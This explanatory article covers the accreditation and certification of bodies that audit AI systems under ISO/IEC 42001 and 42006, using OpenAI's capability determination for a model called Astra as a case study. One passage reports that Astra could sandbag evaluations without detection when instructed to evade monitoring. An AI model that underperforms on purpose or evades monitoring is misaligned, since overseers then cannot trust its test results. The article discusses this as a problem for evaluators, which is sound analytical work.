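# Accreditation and certification of bodies that audit or evaluate AI systems

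## What are accreditation, certification and licensing, and what is being checked?

Accreditation, certification and licensing are three ways for an outside body to vouch for someone's work. A certification body checks a company, product or person against a written standard and issues a certificate if they meet it. An accreditation body checks the certification body. A licensing authority, usually part of the state, decides who may do a certain kind of work. Factories, food producers and laboratories have been subject to such arrangements for decades, but they are recent for developers of artificial intelligence. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, dates from 2023, and ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify against it, dates from July 2025.

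Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, have begun to test them for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. The company then has to judge whether the model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Outsiders can seldom check that judgement themselves, so the central question here is whether they can rely on a certificate instead. A certificate for how a company manages AI covers something different from a finding about what one of its models can do, and distinguishing the two requires some vocabulary.

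### The chain of assurance

Most of that vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish standards jointly. Their glossary for the field, ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020), defines *conformity assessment* as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A requirement is any stated need or expectation, and it can be loose or detailed. The object assessed can be a toaster, a production process, a person, a company or a claim. Readers can therefore learn little from a certificate unless they know which object was assessed and which requirement it had to meet.

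Assessors also differ in their stake in the result. A first-party check is one that an organisation makes of itself or its own product. A second-party check is made by someone with a user's interest, usually a customer auditing a supplier. A third-party check is made by someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. *Certification* is by definition a third party's statement, whereas a company's statement about itself is a *declaration*. ISO/IEC count a hired consultant as the first party if the consultant works on the company's behalf and under its control. In AI, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes outside specialists who design tailor-made tests for a developer's internal use. This is first-party work if the developer directs it.

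A developer that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 first needs an *AI management system*. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes this as the elements of an organisation that establish its policies and objectives for AI, along with the processes for achieving them. The system covers areas such as risk management, data quality, security, ethics and the checking of algorithms. The developer then engages a certification body, whose auditors gather evidence and judge how far the developer meets the requirements, which have to be settled before the audit begins. The certification body reviews the findings, decides whether to certify the developer and, if so, issues a certificate with a stated scope. It then repeats parts of this process at intervals, which is called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the developer stops meeting the standard.

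An accreditation body checks whether a certification body is fit to do this work. The glossary defines *accreditation* as a third party's formal demonstration of a body's "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific assessment activities. Accreditation to certify against ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, therefore does not show that a certifier can audit the management of AI. Every certifier of management systems works to ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI because, as ISO (2025) explains, the auditors "themselves need specialised knowledge". Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, ANAB in the United States and Cofrac in France, must themselves meet ISO/IEC 17011, which covers their competence, consistent operation and impartiality, according to ANSI's *General Comformity Assessment*.

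Accreditation bodies assess one another because no higher body assesses them. Representatives of several bodies examine a member or applicant against agreed requirements. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the agreements based on these assessments. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, the organisation of that name took over from both on 1 January 2026. Its single mutual recognition arrangement covers what the two earlier ones covered (IAF, 2026). UKAS sums up the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", meaning that a British certifier's accreditation should count in Japan without a second assessment there.

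Each body in this chain vouches for the one directly below it. The accreditation body's statement is about the certifier, not the developer or its models. Some certificates have no accreditation behind them, so ISO directs anyone who wants to check one to CertSearch, a database that shows the status of both the certificate and the accreditation. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but does not "of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

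### What each kind of body vouches for

Certifiers of management systems are one of several kinds of body that can seek accreditation. The table gives the standard for each kind, following a list in Cofrac's *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*.

| Kind of body | Standard it works to | What it vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier of management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | An organisation's policies and processes meet a management standard |
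| Certifier of products, processes and services | ISO/IEC 17065 | A particular product, process or service meets its requirements |
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | A characteristic of an item, measured by a set procedure |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | An item meets detailed requirements or, in the inspector's professional judgement, general ones |
| Certifier of persons | ISO/IEC 17024 | A person has the competence that a scheme demands |
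| Validation and verification body | ISO/IEC 17029 | A claim is plausible for a future use (validation) or true of past events or results (verification) |

Certifying how a bakery manages food safety is different from testing its bread. A bakery may hold a certificate under ISO 22000, the management standard for food safety, which IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) lists among the familiar examples. This means an auditor has looked at how the bakery controls hygiene. Finding out whether this morning's loaf contains salmonella takes a laboratory measurement. Good hygiene makes a clean loaf more likely, so the certificate is some indirect evidence about the bread, but nobody would accept it in place of a test after an outbreak.

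ISO/IEC allow a product certifier to use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice. The certifier must still assess the product against the product's own requirements.

### Licences for evaluators and licences for models

A *licence* is a legal permission, and a body that does the work without one breaks the law. Accreditation need not be backed by law. ISO/IEC list several possible sources of an accreditation body's authority, including government, contracts and market acceptance. If the authority rests only on market acceptance, a certifier can operate without accreditation, and its customers can decide whether that matters to them. Governments can combine the two, for instance by licensing only accredited bodies, so that a body must be found competent before it can legally do the work.

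In AI policy, "licensing" can refer to two different proposals: authorising evaluators to test AI models, or requiring a model to pass a test before it may be used. British road law has both kinds of rule for cars. A garage needs the government's authorisation before it may test cars for roadworthiness, and a car more than three years old needs a pass from such a garage before anyone may drive it on the road.

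A legislature can license evaluators without licensing models, or models without licensing evaluators. If it licenses only evaluators, one of them may report that a model is dangerous, but nobody has to act on the report unless another rule or the developer's own policy requires it. If it licenses only models, the authority needs test results from someone and must still decide whose tests to trust. The proposals for *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that would assess how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, would have government license the evaluator.

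An evaluator measures a model's capabilities or behaviour, while an auditor checks an organisation, a system or a claim against stated criteria. One firm can do both jobs, but they require different skills. The Frontier Model Forum draws a similar distinction between two kinds of outside assessment. In what it calls confirmation, the assessor checks whether the developer ran its own tests properly and drew conclusions that the results support. In robustness work, the assessor tests the model afresh using its own methods. The Forum says that accreditation standards for such assessors are still at an early stage and that few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely.

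### How a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold

A *capability threshold determination* is a conclusion about whether a model has reached a level of ability that calls for safeguards. Frontier developers set these thresholds in their own safety policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with a published policy in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind has since updated its policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from version 3.0 to version 3.1, in April 2026. A determination has six steps in a fixed order: a threshold, a test, the elicitation of the model's abilities, a score, a conclusion and a safeguard. OpenAI went through all six publicly in August and September 2026 with a model named Astra.

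The threshold came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The levels are meant to mark a growing risk of "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with tools but no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws the software's makers do not yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

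The wording of this threshold may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was revising the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the existing Critical threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes testing with both automated benchmarks, some public and some private, and assessments led by human experts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks OpenAI used, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

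*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do, through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. The meaning of a score depends on this effort. OpenAI's threshold is about a model with tools, so a test without tools would not have measured the capability it covers. A model in its public form may also refuse to attack anything, which is evidence about its safeguards but not about its skill. To compare Astra with an earlier model, OpenAI used the version with the permissions it gives to approved cyber defenders, rather than the default public version.

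A capable model might also underperform on purpose. The *Preparedness Framework* calls this sandbagging and prescribes either a method of elicitation that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, reported that the model could underperform on evaluations without being caught when testers instructed it to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra complied with safety restrictions more than its predecessor did. Still, the sandbagging result makes a low score from such a model harder to take at face value than a high one.

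Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that might reflect memory if the flaws and their solutions were in its training data, a problem testers call contamination. OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, triggered by opening a single file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

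On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board.

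OpenAI began adding safeguards before the conclusion was firm. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and it extended automatic monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. By the release on 3 September it had encrypted saved copies of the model, added an evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it, and reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened and tested protections. An auditor with access to the documents could examine whether that meets the framework's requirement, which is a different kind of question from whether Astra really is Critical.

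### Validity

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a test score for a given use. Full marks on a written water safety test, for example, support the conclusion that a child knows the rules of the pool. They do not support the conclusion that the child can swim fifty metres, even if the marking improves or a second sitting produces the same marks. Poor elicitation, which means testing an ability in a way that gives it no chance to appear, also undermines validity. If the child had to swim in heavy boots, failure would show very little about whether they can swim.

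Validity in this sense is different from the "validation" in the last row of the table, which is a service that a body performs on a claim.

The Frontier Model Forum gives examples from AI that resemble the swimming test. A model's good answers to questions about pathogens may reflect knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to help build a weapon. "Capture the flag" cybersecurity exercises, in which the player hunts for a hidden token, may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks. A reviewer of such tests needs to understand both the science of testing and the dangerous subject itself, and the Forum acknowledges that few people understand both.

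Astra's determination relied partly on expert judgement. ExploitBench tests known flaws, but the threshold concerns unknown ones, so even an uncontaminated score of 100% would not have been enough. The expert assessments come much closer, because in them the model found and exploited new flaws. But the threshold covers "many" hardened critical systems, and the expert work that OpenAI described on 1 September covers one browser and one operating system. Going from those two to "many" requires inferring that the skill carries over to other targets. That inference is reasonable and probably correct, but it is expert opinion, closer to the inspector's professional judgement in the table than to a laboratory's measurement.

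The direction of the conclusion also matters. If OpenAI was too quick to call Astra Critical, the result was some delay and unnecessary friction for users. Concluding from an equally small number of systems that Astra fell short of Critical would have been far more troubling, because a model that fails on two targets may succeed on a third, or on the same two with better tools. A few clear successes can be enough to support a finding of danger, but a finding of safety has to rest on failures, which are only as informative as the elicitation behind them.

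Three months later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a test of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The target was a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This does not prove the determination right, because a simulation is not a real critical system. But it is evidence from a different tester and a different test, and it is relevant to the threshold's second condition, attacks from start to finish on hardened targets, which OpenAI's published examples had addressed less directly.

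## What does ISO/IEC 42006 require of a certification body?

Most of the rules for certifying an AI management system come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general 2015 standard that is not specific to AI and covers contracts, impartiality, staff, audits, complaints and records. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, without a common framework companies could get very different audit results depending on who audited them. Many of the requirements that ISO/IEC 42006 adds concern what auditors know. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), links these requirements to the newness of the market. Europe may soon have its own edition. The standards body CEN put a draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), out for public comment from August to October 2026.

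ISO/IEC 42006 costs 159 Swiss francs, but India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) has reproduced most of its clauses in a public checklist dated April 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. A certifier seeking accreditation fills in where its own documents address each clause, and NABCB's assessors mark whether it complies. The requirements described below come mainly from that checklist. NABCB labels the ISO/IEC 42006 clauses separately, so readers can distinguish the requirements that are new for AI from those that already applied to every certifier.

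### Impartiality, insurance and outsourcing

A certifier that audits a client it has advised is assessing its own work. The general standard therefore bars certifiers from all management system consultancy, and from carrying out internal audits for the clients they certify. If a firm with ties to the certifier has advised the client, the accepted remedy is to wait two years before certifying. The same wait applies to an auditor who used to be the client's consultant.

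ISO/IEC 42006 restricts what else a certifier may do for a client that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certifier may not consult for that client on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, so it could not, for example, act as the client's external data protection officer. It may not recommend specific solutions for the client's AI systems, or run a rehearsal that shortens the real audit. It also may not carry out an internal audit and call it an "inspection" or an "assessment". It may teach public courses with generic content and check before the audit whether the client is ready. During an audit, its staff can point out where the client could improve, as long as they do not prescribe how.

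These rules address bias from giving advice more than bias from the fees that clients pay. The general standard requires the certifier to examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but a certifier that denies a client certification still risks losing that client.

A firm that helps a frontier AI developer design tests for dangerous capabilities is giving specific advice about an AI system, so the ban on advice would prevent it from also certifying that developer. The ban is sensible, but very few organisations understand such tests, and it stops some of them from certifying the developers they advise.

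The general standard requires certifiers to have adequate arrangements for liability, such as insurance or reserves. ISO/IEC 42006 requires an insurance policy or an alternative mechanism that covers personal injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to the annual revenue of the certifier's clients. A certifier of a large frontier developer would therefore need far more cover than one whose clients are small software firms. But according to a note to the clause, the cover is for breaches of organisational obligations, where someone has not complied with ISO/IEC 42001, and "is not product liability". The policy therefore probably would not compensate someone harmed by a defect in a certified developer's model.

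The general standard allows a certifier to outsource work, but ISO/IEC 42006 also prohibits this for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The certifier can still contract outside individuals, including employees of other organisations, because the general standard does not count that as outsourcing. For example, it could hire a researcher from an evaluator such as METR on a personal contract, but it could not outsource part of the audit to METR.

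### What auditors must know

The certifier has to set competence criteria for three groups of staff: those who review applications and choose the audit team, those who audit, and those who review the audit report and decide on the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 lists the subjects these staff must know, but the certifier defines how deep their knowledge has to be.

Every auditor must know certain subjects, and at least one person on the team must know the others. The table lists the main subjects. A *control*, in the second row, is a measure an organisation takes to deal with a risk, such as checking training data for errors.

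| Every auditor | The team collectively |
|---|---|
| How to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and the principles of auditing | Technical aspects of the activity under audit |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and the other documents used in certification | All the controls listed in ISO/IEC 42001 and how organisations implement them |
| General AI concepts and terms, and the life cycle of an AI system | Risk management, impact assessment, data quality and bias |
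| Who is responsible for what in the governance of AI | Legal obligations that apply to AI |
| Terms, technologies, practices and risks of the client's sector | Good practice on trustworthy AI in that industry, and software development |
| Tools and methods for managing AI | Algorithms, data science and processes such as machine learning |

An individual auditor therefore doesn't need to understand machine learning well if a colleague on the team does. ISO/IEC accept that one person may not have all the necessary skills, which is reasonable, since few people know both data science and data protection law.

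The audit team must also collectively be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. For example, if the auditors find complaints that a hiring tool rejected qualified women, they should be able to work out whether the fault lay in the checks on data, the impact assessment or the supervision of the tool after its release.

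ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum qualifications for each auditor:

- professional education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time practical work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of work related to AI
- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems and the management of audits
- within the past five years, at least ten days of auditing or three complete management system audits, under the supervision of a more experienced auditor
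- up-to-date knowledge of AI systems and auditing, kept current through further training and audits

The wording doesn't specify whether the year related to AI can fall within the four years, or what that year must contain. Someone who spent it building language models would qualify, and a data protection officer who spent it reviewing the privacy terms of a company's chatbot apparently would too. The auditing experience need not involve AI, since ISO/IEC give audits of quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) as qualifying examples.

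The same minimums apply to staff who review audit reports or handle appeals. The person who makes the final decision needs no experience of information technology or AI, provided that someone else has reviewed the report.

The leader of an audit team must meet stricter requirements. A leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three management system audits, and must have experience of audits supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Hardly anyone could have met the second requirement in July 2025, so ISO/IEC 42006 has a transition rule that allows three information-security audits to count in place of three AI audits. The clause does not make clear whether this rule applies to the leader's own audits, the supervisor's or both.

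NABCB's text gives the period as up to two years after the year of publication. The draft Japanese edition from the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), *JIS Q42006*, counts the two years from the year after 2025, so the rule should run to the end of 2027.

An information-security audit is a reasonable substitute when it comes to auditing skill. Both kinds of audit follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and an auditor who can tell a working security process from one that exists only on paper can probably do the same for AI. It is a poor substitute for knowledge of AI, where the only safeguards are the single year of experience and any criteria the certifier adds. The end of the transition will be of limited help, because from 2028 new leaders will need a background in auditing AI management systems but not in testing models.

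### An audit from application to recertification

The client first applies for a certificate with a particular scope. Under the general standard, the client must also disclose any outsourced processes that affect its compliance and name any consultant who worked on the management system. The certifier checks that it is competent to do the audit, works out what skills the team needs, and accepts or declines the application.

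ISO/IEC 42006 links the scope to the *statement of applicability*, the client's list of the controls it applies or leaves out. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It must also check that the client's risk assessment extends to the boundaries of the scope and covers any links across them, such as a data centre shared with another company. A client that submits a medical chatbot could not leave out the risk of bad medical advice. But the clauses do not require a client to submit every AI system it has.

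ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ask before the audit whether the client will withhold anything because it is confidential or sensitive. The standard gives source code, raw data and records about the design and effectiveness of controls as examples. If so, the certifier decides whether it can still audit the management system adequately. If it cannot, it must tell the client that the audit will not take place until the client arranges suitable access. The two sides also agree on safeguards for trade secrets and other protected information.

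So a developer can withhold its code and data and still get a certificate if the certifier thinks the other evidence is good enough. Often it will be. For example, records of how staff check training data for errors may tell an auditor more about those checks than the data would. But a frontier developer is likely to be most protective of the detailed results of its tests on biological weapons, because a leak could help an attacker. In that case the records are largely the sensitive material itself, and an auditor who can't see them knows only that a test took place. The clause lets the certifier refuse to proceed, but refusing delays its fee. If the certifier goes ahead, the clause itself does not require it to record why.

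The first audit then has two stages. In stage 1, which is mostly reading, the auditors obtain the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires and learn about the design of the client's management system, its approach to assessing risk, and its policies on AI and information security. They write a report, which the certifier must review before stage 2. The certifier must also confirm that the stage 2 team has the necessary competence.

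The aims of stage 2 in ISO/IEC 42006 are to evaluate whether the client has put its management system into effect and to confirm that it follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. For example, if a developer's procedure requires a safety committee to approve each model before release, the auditors might pick three releases and ask for the committee's minutes. They also interview staff and watch them at work. Because the auditors see only samples, the general standard requires them to tell the client that their conclusions are uncertain.

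If one of the three releases has no minutes, the auditors record a *nonconformity*, which is a failure to meet a requirement. They must name the requirement and give the evidence, but they may not suggest the cause or the solution, which the client has to work out. If the nonconformity is major, the certifier must verify that the client has fixed the problem before granting the certificate. If it cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. If the nonconformity is minor, the certifier only needs to accept the client's plan for fixing it. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate.

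ISO/IEC 42006 adds three audit objectives: to determine whether the management system is effective, to ensure that the client has identified the controls it needs based on its risk assessment, and to determine whether the client has met its objectives for the system. The second gives auditors some room to question the client's choices as well as its record-keeping. How demanding the third is depends on how ambitious the client was in setting its own objectives.

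A certificate lasts for up to three years. The general standard requires a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, except in the year of recertification, and the first must take place within twelve months of the decision to certify. Surveillance audits always cover the client's internal audits, its handling of complaints, earlier nonconformities and any changes, but need not cover the whole management system. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must also adapt its surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems and justify the programme it chooses. In the third year, before the certificate expires, the certifier audits the whole management system again for recertification. If the client refuses these audits or persistently fails to meet the requirements, the certifier must suspend the certificate. If the client does not fix the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate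 or narrows its scope.

A yearly audit cycle suits an organisation whose processes change slowly, but frontier models change faster. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning of possible Critical capability. A developer could go through a similar episode entirely between two surveillance audits.

Two provisions reduce this problem. Under the general standard, the client must tell the certifier without delay about major changes to its management system, and the certifier can respond with an audit at short notice. ISO/IEC 42006 goes further in an annex that JSA translated in full. If the client's management system covers AI systems that are high-risk or serve a sensitive purpose, such as health or safety-critical uses, the certifier must agree with the client on extra surveillance. They can agree on indicators whose change would justify an additional audit. A certifier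 and a frontier developer could choose "a model may have reached a capability threshold" as such an indicator, though ISO/IEC 42006 does not require this.

### How Annex A sets audit time

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006, a binding part of the standard, is meant to keep certifiers from cutting audit time to compete on price, since auditors with less time will find less. NABCB's checklist leaves the annex out, but JSA's draft contains all of it. Japan adopted the final edition as JSA's *JIS Q 42006* (2026) on 20 August 2026, without changing the technical content of the international standard.

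The calculation starts with the number of people involved in the life cycle of the client's AI systems. This includes contract staff who work under the client's control, and part-time staff count in proportion to their hours. The calculation also depends on the client's role. A *producer* designs and develops AI systems, a *provider* offers products or services that use them, and a *user* only uses them. Providers and users need about two-thirds of a producer's audit time, while a client with several roles needs about a third more than a producer. The table gives some rows from Annex A, in auditor days of eight hours.

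| People involved in the AI life cycle | Producer | Provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 426–625 | 16.5 | 11 | 22 |
| 876–1,175 | 18.5 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| 4,351–5,450 | 25 | 16.5 | 33.5 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28 | 18.5 | 37.5 |

*Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, gives the same figures for clients with up to 175 people. But it advises clients to count third-party vendors, whereas a note in Annex A excludes external service providers. A client that relies heavily on outside firms could therefore get a noticeably longer or shorter audit depending on whether its certifier follows Sensiba's advice or the note.

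The certifier may not use the figure from the table alone. It has to consider five further factors:

- how many regulatory frameworks apply
- how many AI systems are in scope
- how many of those are high-risk or serve sensitive purposes
- how many contracts with third parties are in scope
- how many controls the client's statement of applicability contains

Annex B gives non-binding guidance on how much time each factor should add. For example, it suggests one day for each additional regulatory framework and a tenth of a day for each control beyond those listed in ISO/IEC 42001.

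One of the worked examples in Annex B concerns a producer with 125 people and a single AI system for use in cars. It operates under two regulatory frameworks, buys training data from two suppliers and has added two controls of its own. The table gives 12 days. The second framework adds 1 day and the two controls add 0.2. The two supplier contracts add nothing, because the basic figure already allows for up to five, and it also allows for one sensitive setting. The initial audit therefore takes:

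12 + 1 + 0.2 = 13.2 auditor days

The certification body should normally spend at least 70% of that time, or about nine days, examining the client, in person or remotely, and the rest planning and writing up. Surveillance should take about a third of the initial time each year, which is 4.4 days here. Recertification should take at least two-thirds of the time a new initial audit would need, or 8.8 days if nothing has changed.

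Annex B offers a second method, in which the certifier scores the client's business and its AI systems, then adjusts the basic time by a percentage. In the example, a producer with 125 people again starts from 12 days. It works in a regulated sector and has two AI systems, one for a sensitive purpose. Its scores lead to an increase of 10% to 50%, for a total of 13.2 to 18 days. Annex A therefore sets a minimum audit time, but certifiers have considerable discretion to add more.

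Audit time rises slowly with the number of people a client has working on AI. A client with several roles and 5,000 people in the AI life cycle starts at 33.5 days, about five times the figure for a client with ten people or fewer. In that time, the auditors have to cover every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001, from policy and staff training to data quality and complaint handling. At a frontier developer, tests for dangerous capabilities would be one of many items the auditors had to cover.

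### Would the team need anyone who understands dangerous-capability tests?

Suppose a developer of frontier language models applies for a certificate covering the development and release of its models, and the certification body sends three auditors. The team leader worked in network security for ten years, including one year protecting an AI product, and has taken part in the necessary information-security audits. The second auditor is a data protection specialist who advised a bank on its chatbot for a year. The third used to build machine-translation software and knows machine learning well. All three have completed the 24 hours of training and the required supervised audits. None has ever tested whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or knows how much elicitation such a test needs.

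This team could meet every numerical minimum in ISO/IEC 42006, and its three members could together cover the subjects in the table of competences. No clause mentions elicitation or tests for dangerous capabilities.

There is still a decent argument that the team falls short. Someone on it must understand the technical aspects of the activity under audit, and a frontier developer's activities include testing models for dangerous capabilities. Every auditor must also know the risks of the client's sector, which for this client include cyberattacks and biological weapons. On this reading, a certifier breaks the rules if it sends nobody who understands the tests.

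The certifier decides how well its auditors must know the sector's risks. It could say that they know enough if they have read the developer's safety policy and can list its thresholds. The standard does not rule out this minimal reading, so the accreditation body that assesses the certifier's criteria decides whether to accept it.

The clause on *technical areas* requires the certifier to define what the team needs to know about each technical area in the client's scope. A note explains that an area can be a field of AI, such as computer vision or natural language processing, an application, such as fraud detection or healthcare, or a combination of the two. For the frontier developer, the field is clearly natural language processing, which the former translation engineer covers. The applications are harder to define, since people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Building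 a biological weapon is a misuse that the developer is trying to prevent, not an application in the usual sense. A certifier that works from a list of intended uses could therefore define its technical areas carefully and still leave out biological weapons.

A certifier can add "testing for dangerous capabilities" as a separate technical area, but it would then have to define the necessary knowledge and find someone who has it. The clause helps a careful certifier justify the cost of a specialist, though certifiers can comply without hiring one.

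The certifier would most likely bring in such a person as a *technical expert*. Under the general standard, an expert does not need an auditor's years of experience or training, and can advise the team but may not act as an auditor. The certifier contracts the expert individually, agrees the expert's role with the client beforehand, and has an auditor accompany and direct the expert during the audit. An outside expert must declare any past or present relationship with the client. The field is small, and many of the best candidates will have worked for a frontier developer or tested its models, so the certifier may have trouble showing that its preferred expert has no conflict of interest.

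A good expert would help the auditors find problems they could miss on their own. Suppose the developer's procedure requires testers to give the model software tools, but the logs show that the decisive test ran without them. The three auditors might read those logs and see nothing wrong. The expert would spot the omission, and the auditors could record a nonconformity because the developer broke its own rule.

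The expert has much less basis for an objection if the rule itself is weak. Suppose the procedure allows testers ten attempts at each task, the developer kept to it, and the expert believes that a hundred attempts would have produced a different result. The auditors could still argue that the developer's risk assessment called for a stronger control, since one of their objectives is to ensure that the client has identified the controls it needs. But they must tie any nonconformity to a specific requirement and to objective evidence, and here the evidence would be one specialist's opinion against another's. If the two sides cannot agree, the general standard requires the auditors to record the disagreement and refer it to the certifier, whose decision-maker may have no experience of AI. The auditors are not allowed to tell the developer to make a hundred attempts, because that would be recommending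 a specific solution. Neither standard requires anyone to run the test again.

It is also unclear whether a technical expert's hours count towards the length of the audit. Under the general standard they do not, but ISO/IEC 42006 describes the times in Annex A as covering the audit team and any technical experts on site, which suggests that they could. A certifier can satisfy both standards by adding the expert's hours on top of the audit time. Under the guidance in Annex B, each additional high-risk system adds between half a day and two days for the whole team. Two days are probably enough for a specialist to read a test report closely and question the people who wrote it, but far too few to repeat the tests.

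## What do national accreditation bodies do, and how far have they got with AI?

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier could decide that its auditors know enough about a frontier developer's risks once they have read the developer's safety policy. The accreditation body is responsible for checking that decision. How useful the check is depends on what its assessors are able to see and how well they understand AI.

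EU law allows each member state one national accreditation body and forbids these bodies from competing with one another. The United States has several competing bodies, including ANAB and the International Accreditation Service (IAS). All of them work to ISO/IEC 17011, whose current edition dates from 2017 (ISMS-AC, 2026). The standard bars an accreditation body from consultancy and from doing the kind of work it accredits, so UKAS cannot sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates itself.

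### From application to suspension

A certifier applies for accreditation for a stated scope, here certification against ISO/IEC 42001. The accreditation body must find assessors who are competent in that scope, which was difficult for a standard that nobody had used before. UKAS set up a technical advisory committee to define good practice and contracted outside specialists. The Dutch accreditation body, Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), split its development costs equally among the three certifiers in its pilot. According to RvA's *Pilot for accreditation of certification of AI management systems under ISO 42001* (2024), certifiers that join in the two years after the pilot each contribute 1,750 euros.

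Assessors start by reviewing the certifier's documents. In India, they use NABCB's checklist, which allows for two rounds of corrections. A certifier could pass this stage with well-written procedures that nobody follows.

The assessors therefore also visit the certifier's office and read the files of real audits. They can check how the certifier calculated the audit time, whether each auditor had the required experience, and whether the person who decided on the certificate had taken no part in the audit.

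In the next step, *witnessing*, an assessor accompanies the certifier's auditors to a client and watches them work. The assessor judges the auditors but does not audit the client or help the team. Because the audit has to be real, a certifier usually needs a client before it is accredited.

The certifier then has to correct any failings. UKAS normally allows 30 days, according to its *Transition Arrangements for Privacy Information Management Systems* (2026). People who took no part in the assessment decide whether to grant accreditation.

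ISO/IEC 17011 limits an accreditation cycle to five years and requires the accreditation body to assess a sample of the certifier's scope at least every two years. Some bodies choose a shorter cycle. For example, a certificate IAS (2026) issued to an Indian certifier in August is valid for four years, provided the certifier passes periodic assessments and resolves any findings.

If a certifier stops meeting the requirements, the accreditation body can suspend its accreditation, withdraw it or reduce its scope. For example, if a certifier of privacy management misses the deadline for a new standard, UKAS suspends its accreditation for up to six months and then withdraws it (*Transition Requirements and Gap Analysis*, 2026).

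### Peer evaluation and the merger

Six regional groups organise peer evaluations among accreditation bodies. The evaluators may accompany a body's assessors to an audit to see how they observe the auditor at work. The evaluators know the work well, but their own bodies will face the same evaluation, and the people who rely on certificates have no comparable role in these evaluations.

The merger of IAF and ILAC is legally complete. The two associations decided to merge in October 2019, and 156 accreditation bodies joined the new organisation in 2025, according to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) describes the successor as a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, and confirms that existing accreditations remain valid and that the regional groups continue their evaluations.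 ANAB expects the old marks to remain in use on certificates until at least 1 January 2029, so an IAF mark on a certificate issued today is no reason to doubt it.

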